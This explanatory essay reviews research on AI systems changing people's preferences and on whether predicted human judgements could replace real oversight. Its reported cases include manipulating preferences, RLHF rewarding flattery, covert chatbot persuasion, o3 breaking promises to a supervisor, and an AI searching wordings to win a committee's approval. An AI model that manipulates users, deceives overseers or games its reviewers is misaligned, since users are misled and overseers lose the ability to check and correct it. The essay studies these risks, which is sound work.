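If a system can change what people want, "satisfy their preferences" becomes an ambiguous goal. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this ambiguity with a mathematical model in which the AI's actions can change a person's reward function.

In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. By his original preferences, seeing the first is worth −100 points, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each later one at +100. A system that adds up Bob's satisfaction at each moment will accept the initial loss whenever it plans three or more steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues also prove more generally that, with two possible sets of preferences, a system that plans far enough ahead will have an incentive to bring about the new set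 if it is easier to satisfy on average than the old one.

Planning over a shorter period removes some of these incentives but not others. A system that considers only the next click still has an incentive to offer clickbait, and would stop only if it accounted for users later losing trust in it.

Holding the system to Bob's initial preferences doesn't solve the problem either. If he was already a conspiracy theorist when the developer collected his judgements, the system will reinforce his beliefs and counter any doubts he develops. Retraining on his latest judgements may not help, because by then he will probably say he wants to stay as he is. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Fresh data protects against drift only if the people supplying it can still judge independently.

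Acting on a person's initial preferences can also lead to an outcome they hate. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition will push him to become one, and he will be miserable and wish he had never started.

They compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's preferences should count, including the current ones, the final ones and those the person would have developed without the AI. Each either encourages some influence that people might object to or makes the system too cautious. The most careful option allows an action only if every version of the person would prefer it to having no AI, which in Bob's case rules out every action.

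They also argue that standard RLHF resembles judging by final preferences, because raters assess an answer after reading it. Training therefore rewards any answer that wins the rater over, even by flattery or by hiding information.

All of this is theory, and Carroll and colleagues chose the numbers in their examples. But no experiment could settle the central difficulty of deciding which kinds of influence are legitimate. The numbers in Bob's case could equally describe a child who hates piano lessons at first and later loves them. Most people would approve of the lessons and condemn the conspiracy theories, so the difference must come from a normative assumption.

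### Could a whole population's opinions lock in?

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) extends the concern from one user to many. In its mathematical model, a group of people tries to estimate a quantity, and each person keeps receiving new, independent evidence about it. They also tell an AI what they believe, and it reports their combined beliefs back to all of them.

The problem is that people count the same evidence twice. The AI's report already includes each person's own belief, but people treat the report as independent confirmation and become more confident. The AI then incorporates their increased confidence and reports it back to them.

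Let a be the weight the AI gives to each person's stated belief, and b the weight each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means treating the other's belief as reliable as one's own. With N people, Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone's beliefs converge on the truth if N × a × b is at most 1. If the product is greater than 1, the group is certain to settle on a false answer. With 100 people, this happens whenever both weights are above 0.1.

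Above this threshold, new evidence doesn't correct the group's errors. The evidence accumulates at a steady rate, while the double-counted confidence multiplies each time it circulates, so early errors soon outweigh anything people learn later. In the chain of models, by contrast, the error stayed small when every round included enough fresh data from people the models had not influenced.

How easily the condition for lock-in is met depends on how the AI combines opinions, though Qiu and colleagues describe the condition as fairly weak. If the AI averaged 100 people's beliefs, giving each a weight of 0.01, the product would equal b, and the group would be safe from lock-in unless people trusted the AI more than their own evidence. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group gets larger. The theorem also doesn't account for people's ability to check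 facts elsewhere.

They also ran a simulation on each of four topics from a Reddit debating forum. In each, 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, held opinions on the topic and consulted an "authority" that had read all their opinions. On all four topics, the opinions converged, usually near one extreme. This shows the process can happen in ordinary language as well as in equations. But the same model also played the authority, so the copies may have been drifting towards the model's prior, as in iterated learning. People differ more from one another and are harder to instruct to trust an authority.

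Qiu and colleagues analysed about 838,000 real users' conversations with ChatGPT models. They measured the variety of concepts related to morals, politics and religion in what users wrote. Over time, this variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. It turned downwards after each of three switches to a newer version of a model, as one would expect if each version fed users' own ideas back to them.

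The evidence is weak, however. When Qiu and colleagues followed individual heavy users and allowed for other influences, all six measures fell after the switches, but only two of the falls were statistically significant. People could also discuss a narrower range of topics without their opinions becoming less varied. The researchers call their results preliminary and recommend randomised experiments.

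### How far can a chatbot move its users?

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran such an experiment on one part of the loop, a chatbot's influence on its users. They built a chatbot, which 3,160 American voters used for four weeks to get accustomed to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version with secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. At the end, some of the others had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

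| Type of persuasion | Shift on a three-question scale | Shift in support for $1,500 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks, covert | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point |
| One conversation, open | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points |

The one-point shift was too small to distinguish from zero. One reason is that the covert chatbot rarely had a chance to mention basic income. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to prompt one. The message also had little effect on the people who received it. Velez and colleagues estimate that it shifted their views by 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. This may be because the mentions were brief, typically about 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open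 one. Participants whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to bring up basic income were no more persuaded than the rest.

Participants who received covert persuasion also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues also replayed the opening messages of these conversations with the instructions for open persuasion, and used a public reward model to score the covert and open replies. The open replies scored lower, so training on ordinary preferences may discourage open persuasion.

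These results are evidence against the more alarming predictions of lock-in, at least for political opinions over a couple of months. In terms of Qiu and colleagues' threshold, people seem to give very little weight to a chatbot's passing remarks. They gave much more weight to the network that judged faces, but it had answered the exact question they were working on, hundreds of times in a row. The risk may therefore be greatest where people repeatedly consult a model on the same kind of judgement, as when a recruiter screens applications or a rater sees a model's judgement before giving their own.

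The experiment tested a chatbot that argued against its users. The loops that Carroll, Qiu and their colleagues describe can also work through agreement, when a model repeats people's existing views until people hold them more firmly. Users have less reason to notice or resent this. It also requires no secret instructions, because training a model on users' approval already encourages it to agree with them.

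## If a model can predict what people would say, are people still needed?

New human judgements can stop a chain of models from drifting, but they are slow and expensive to collect. If a model could predict what people would say, a developer might use its predictions instead of asking them. Researchers at Google DeepMind argued against this in a December 2024 post, which led to a useful exchange with a reader.

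*Human-AI Complementarity* (Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, 2024) discusses amplified oversight, which means using AI to help people check work that is too difficult for them to check alone. An AI system might assist the raters, or people and AI might each judge the cases on which they are more reliable. In a 2025 paper also called *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested this on fact-checking and found that combined human and AI ratings did better than either alone.

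Bridgers and colleagues argued that people are "definitionally more accurate" than any AI about human values, whereas a factual claim is true or false whoever checks it. They thought AI might become good at predicting what people would want in unfamiliar situations, but would probably have to ask them what they want in completely new ones. They also pointed out that human values keep changing.

### Bridgers and Steiner

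Charlie Steiner, an alignment researcher, disagreed in the comments. He argued that people answer differently in different contexts, so someone has to interpret their answers before acting on them. A person may even reject their own answer when asked about it, or say they would rather trust some other process, possibly an AI. If people were always accurate, both the first answer and the later one would have to be right. Steiner also expected AI to become smart enough to predict human behaviour in new situations. He saw this as partly bad news, because safety plans could no longer rely on an AI needing people to tell it what they want.

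Sophie Bridgers, who trained in cognitive science, replied for the group that real people can be wrong about what their values imply, especially in a hurry, but that a human value has to be one that humans hold. If nobody would endorse an AI's action even under the best conditions, she argued, the action doesn't fit human values.

She also suggested better ways of asking. To write a constitution for an AI, for example, carefully chosen and trained participants could discuss a series of questions, and the AI could turn their answers into a draft and show how it would act on that draft in various situations. The participants would then criticise the draft, and the AI could object when a criticism contradicted something they had said earlier.

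Steiner agreed that people are the source of information about human values, but thought that trying to make them accurate would fail. He argued that people aren't consistent even in neutral conditions, and that their conclusions depend on what they happen to read and how someone frames the arguments. Some people may also regard their snap judgements as an important part of being human. He would rather have AI learn a notion of human values that is robust to inconsistency and disagreement.

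Steiner described a committee reviewing an AI's proposal as "a physical system that can be predicted". Before an important decision, a good enough AI could predict the committee's verdict and treat the prediction as feedback. If the prediction was accurate, the committee wouldn't need to meet. Steiner thought this might even be safer, since an AI can manipulate a real committee.

Bridgers asked how anyone would know the predictions were accurate. People would have to evaluate them, though she accepted that people could do less if the AI passed that evaluation. They would still have to do some checking, because values change and the system might drift. She also warned that an AI able to predict people's values perfectly might still deceive them.

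Both sides have a point, and their claims are compatible. People can be the source of a fact without being the only way to find it out. The winner of an election is by definition whoever gets the most votes under the rules, yet a good enough poll could predict the winner the day before. But we know which polls are good only because elections take place. Steiner's argument begins with "if the prediction is accurate", and Bridgers is asking what would justify believing that it is.

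### Coherent extrapolated volition

The idea of acting on predicted judgements is much older than this exchange. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, introduces it with the example of Fred, who has to choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky distinguishes Fred's decision, which is to take box A, from his "volition", which is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

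Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition applies this to everyone alive. A powerful AI would model people's minds and work out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had spent longer developing together. The wish to be a better person matters when someone's desires conflict. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes hatred never justifies killing and would be horrified once his hatred faded. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

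The AI would act only where many people's extrapolated wishes agree. This is not a majority vote, because a strong, clear wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused preference held by 60%. It would also take less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Yudkowsky lists three reasons for caution about an extrapolated wish:

- Spread: the wish is hard to predict or depends on chance.
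- Muddle: the wish contradicts itself, as when someone would refuse a banana if they got one and complain if they didn't.
- Distance: the wish would be hard to explain to the person as they are now.

If people's wishes turned out to be too chaotic, a young AI of this kind would call a programmer or shut down rather than guess. Yudkowsky also intended the scheme only as a starting point, which people's extrapolated wishes could replace with something else.

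### Indirect normativity

Yudkowsky described the ideal in what he called poetic terms. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to define one precisely. Indirect normativity is Nick Bostrom's name for giving an AI a procedure for finding out what is valuable instead of a list of values. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* expresses the idea as a utility function:

U(w) = how good I would judge world w to be, after an idealised process of reflection

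The AI then takes whichever action has the highest expected U.

Christiano's process begins with a simulation of one person's brain, in a simulated environment with unlimited computing power. The person can think for as long as they like and eventually outputs a number, which the AI tries to maximize. In *Formalizing value extrapolation*, an online discussion of the proposal, Christiano expected the person to first make the environment pleasant and create a community of other simulated people to work with.

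The AI only has to reason about what this simulation would output. Actually running it might take more computing power than the universe could supply. We can be fairly sure that a decent person, given endless time to reflect, would not recommend torture, and an AI that reasons as well as we do could reach the same conclusion.

One participant in the discussion objected with a thought experiment in which the definition contains the brain data only in an encrypted form that the AI can't break. The definition would still pick out the same values, but the AI couldn't learn from it that torture is bad and would need evidence about people to know that. So a precise definition of an ideal doesn't replace knowing what people are like.

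*Extrapolating values without outsourcing* objects that Christiano's definition leaves the hard part to the simulated people. It does, and that is also its appeal, because nobody has to settle moral philosophy before writing the definition. But the result can only be as good as what those people decide to do. Christiano claimed only that, as far as he knew, his definition was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences. He did not consider it an adequate solution to controlling AI.

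### Whose reflection, and in what order?

Even a perfect prediction of what people would say can leave the verdict open. Suppose three doctors must decide whether a medical chatbot should tell a patient about a bad test result at once, tell them only if they ask, or refer them to a doctor. Ana prefers telling at once, then telling on request, then referral. Ben prefers telling on request, then referral, then telling at once. Chloe prefers referral, then telling at once, then telling on request. If they vote on two options and then put the winner against the third, any of the three can win, depending on which two they vote on first.

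| First vote | Winner | Final choice |
|---|---|---|
| At once or on request | At once | Referral |
| On request or referral | On request | At once |
| Referral or at once | Referral | On request |

A model could predict every vote correctly and still have no verdict to report until someone chose the order.

Individuals have a similar problem, because an argument that persuades someone may affect how they hear the next one. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist may know that reading it would convert them, and might call this brainwashing even though they would call it insight afterwards. We can't determine from this forecast, even though it is accurate, whether their ideal self should have read the book.

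Asking the ideal self which kind of reflection to trust is too easy a test. Carlsmith points out that someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips could also come to approve of the brainwashing. There is also no obvious point at which to stop adding reflection. If ten copies of a person thinking for a thousand years would be a good authority, a hundred copies might be better.

The choice of people matters too. Christiano's process starts with one person, so the result may depend on who that person is. Yudkowsky includes everyone, but admits that 80% of people might, on reflection, want to exclude the other 20%. He refuses to rule this out in advance because he thinks doing so would impose the programmers' morality on everyone else.

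The person may also change beyond recognition. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate machines running calculations that the present Carlsmith can't understand. The present Carlsmith would rather have happy puppies. It is unclear whether he is missing something precious or the imagined version has gone wrong.

The best reply is that different ways of reflecting might still agree on a lot. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that many of his possible ideal selves would want to maximise helium or eat as many bricks as they can. An AI could act where nearly every reasonable way of reflecting leads to the same verdict and leave other questions open, much as Yudkowsky proposed. This would help with some decisions, though nobody knows how many, and it would not help the three doctors.

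Even if people had agreed on a committee and its procedure, and a model could predict its verdicts, there would still be four possible reasons to consult the real committee: information, verification, conduct and authority. Better prediction affects each differently.

### Information

One reason people are still needed is that a model can ask them what they want in a new situation when it doesn't know. This reason weakens as prediction improves, and it may weaken faster than Bridgers and colleagues expected. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that our values have a rational structure, so a model can infer some of them from others and not only from behaviour. For example, a model that knew landowners wanted quiet and the use of their land might have worked out that they would object to an aeroplane flying just above the roof but not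 to one far overhead.

Moral change is harder to predict. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. He thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A model that perfectly predicted their answers would have advised against allowing it. To do better, it would have had to predict how their views, or their descendants' views, would change.

How people's judgements change depends partly on events that haven't happened and choices people haven't made. A model might assign probabilities to several possible futures, but it would need new evidence to know which one came about. It could get much of that evidence by observing people, without asking them to rate anything. So better prediction reduces the need for raters much more than it reduces the need for current evidence about people.

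A model that predicts what people think about a question also relies on people continuing to think about it. Yudkowsky worries that if people consulted their extrapolated volition instead of inventing their own philosophies, the answer might one day be that the only method they know is to ask their volition.

### Verification

A developer can show that a model accurately predicts a committee's verdicts only by comparing its predictions with the verdicts of a real committee. If the model predicts 300 verdicts without a mistake, we can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%, provided that those cases were a random sample of the ones it will face. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the developer would need the committee to decide about 3,000 cases, and the model would have to predict every verdict correctly.

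As predictions improve, a developer might reasonably check a smaller share of them. Some checking is still needed, because accuracy on the original sample doesn't show that a model will be right about new kinds of cases or people whose views have changed. Current models are also far less accurate than Steiner assumes. The best simulations of individual Americans matched their survey answers less often than those people matched their own answers when asked again.

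The checks are informative only if the committee judges independently. Prewitt (2024), in *Will AI Improve Exponentially At Value Judgments?*, warns that people may defer to a model's predictions, which would make the model look more accurate without improving it. Suppose a model matches 80% of the judgements people would make alone. If people see its answer first and adopt it in half of the cases where they would have disagreed, it will match 90%. This influence can last even when people no longer see the model's answers, as it did for the participants who absorbed a network's bias about faces. Committee members would therefore have to commit to an answer before seeing the prediction, and some of them should probably be people who rarely use the model.

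Prewitt goes further and argues that no test could show anything worthwhile about how good an AI's value judgements are, because predicting people's answers is different from judging well, and people can be wrong. This is too pessimistic, because tests can reveal clear failures. In the reworded moral scenarios, for example, GPT-4o-mini condemned closing a lift door on a mosquito. But Prewitt is right that passing such tests would not show that a model had better moral judgement than we do.

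The older proposals are even harder to verify. We can check a predicted verdict against a real committee's decision, but not against what the committee would decide after a thousand years of reflection. Yudkowsky considers appointing a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But he also expects that something about even a very good future would horrify us, as our time would horrify the people of 1800. The Judge might therefore reject a good outcome, and nobody could correct the mistake.

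Yudkowsky's own rule is not to trust anything "until you see that it works better than you do". When a model predicts what people would conclude after reflection, it is hard to say how we would see this. The more the idealized people differ from actual people, the less actual people's answers can confirm that the prediction is correct.

### Conduct

A model may know what people want and do something else, just as a con artist can be good at predicting people and still cheat them. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about helping raters, Bridgers (2024) mentions a parent who tells a child that they don't want to see anything on the floor, then comes back to find all the toys piled on the bed. The child probably knew what the parent meant.

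In a more serious case, from Højmark and colleagues' experiment with OpenAI's o3, a late version of the model was trained on documents describing company leaders who wanted honesty and a grader that rewarded finishing the task. It then broke its promise to a supervisor 87% of the time. The documents already described what the leaders wanted, so better information about that would not have helped.

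If Anyone Builds It, a website that accompanies a book on the dangers of AI, argues that we should expect this gap. A model trained on human text learns facts about words such as "kindness" because they help it predict the next word, but this doesn't mean that kindness will guide what it does. The website accepts that human data makes human concepts more prominent in a model's thinking, but says that caring about them in exactly the right way is a narrow target. The o3 experiment supports the distinction between knowing about human values and acting on them. It is much weaker evidence that training can't connect the two, because those versions of o3 had no safety training.

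Conduct also complicates Steiner's suggestion that a predicted committee would be harder to manipulate. An AI can put a proposal to a real committee only a few times, but it could try thousands of wordings on a simulated one. Suppose the committee would wrongly approve a bad proposal for 1% of wordings. If these errors are independent, an AI that tries 300 wordings has a 95% chance of finding one that wins approval. More accurate prediction wouldn't prevent this, because the real committee would have approved that wording too.

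People discussing Christiano's proposal similarly worried that the AI might influence the simulated people into choosing an easy goal. One suggestion was that the simulation should take no input from the AI. A developer could likewise fix in advance how proposals reach the predicted committee, so that the AI can't search for a winning version. Steiner's idea seems to need some protection of this kind.

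Better prediction therefore doesn't reduce concerns about a model's conduct, and may increase them, since a model that predicts its overseers well can also predict what they will miss. Asking raters for more opinions about honesty adds little if the model can already predict those opinions, but someone still has to see what the model is doing and be able to stop it. Other AI systems can do part of this monitoring, though their developers then have to check the monitors' conduct too.

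### Authority

If a polling company had correctly predicted every election for fifty years, a government could save a lot of money by cancelling the next one and swearing in the predicted winner. Most people would object, even if they were sure the prediction was right. A voter's right to choose doesn't depend on being hard to predict, and Prewitt notes that we accept some answers because of who decided, not because the decision is always correct.

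A surgeon who is certain that a patient would consent to an operation still has to ask. The surgeon may act on a prediction of what the patient would want only when asking is impossible, such as when the patient is unconscious and can't wait. Similarly, even if a model can predict that a committee would approve a proposal, the committee can still be asked, so its actual approval is still needed.

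Yudkowsky gives people's actual judgements more authority than his proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, might suggest. He writes that a helpful person should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily accept, and that if the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". He gives coherent extrapolated volition no moral authority, and says he would not be obliged to change his opinions to match it. He also expects direct voting to take over once people are wise enough.

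He also considers that people might not want a machine to predict them. In that case, he says, the AI would discover this and the attempt would fail harmlessly. But that safeguard also relies on a prediction, because the AI would be working out whether people consent rather than asking them.

A right to decide doesn't rule out help from AI. Prewitt thinks people can reasonably use AI to explore choices such as whom to marry or which career to pursue. But he regards letting AI influence the value judgement itself as an abdication of responsibility.

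Applying a rule can be hard to separate from deciding what it means. An AI that decides who qualifies for a disability benefit applies rules to facts, but each decision also settles what the law means for the applicant. Even if the AI predicted an official's decisions perfectly, the applicant could reasonably want a person to be accountable for the result.

Someone who cares only about outcomes could reject this argument, because they would value a right to decide only for its tendency to produce better decisions or protect people from abuse. Authority would then add nothing to the other three reasons, and a sufficiently accurate and trustworthy predictor could replace the voters. Measuring a model's accuracy can't settle this disagreement, because the disagreement is about what an accurate AI would be entitled to do.

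For those who do accept the right to decide, better prediction doesn't weaken it, but people can exercise that right sparingly. They already let accountants, doctors and elected representatives make many decisions for them. Steiner was right that people might endorse a process that doesn't involve them, and a real committee could choose to let a model predict its routine verdicts. But its members would have to make that choice themselves and be able to reverse it.
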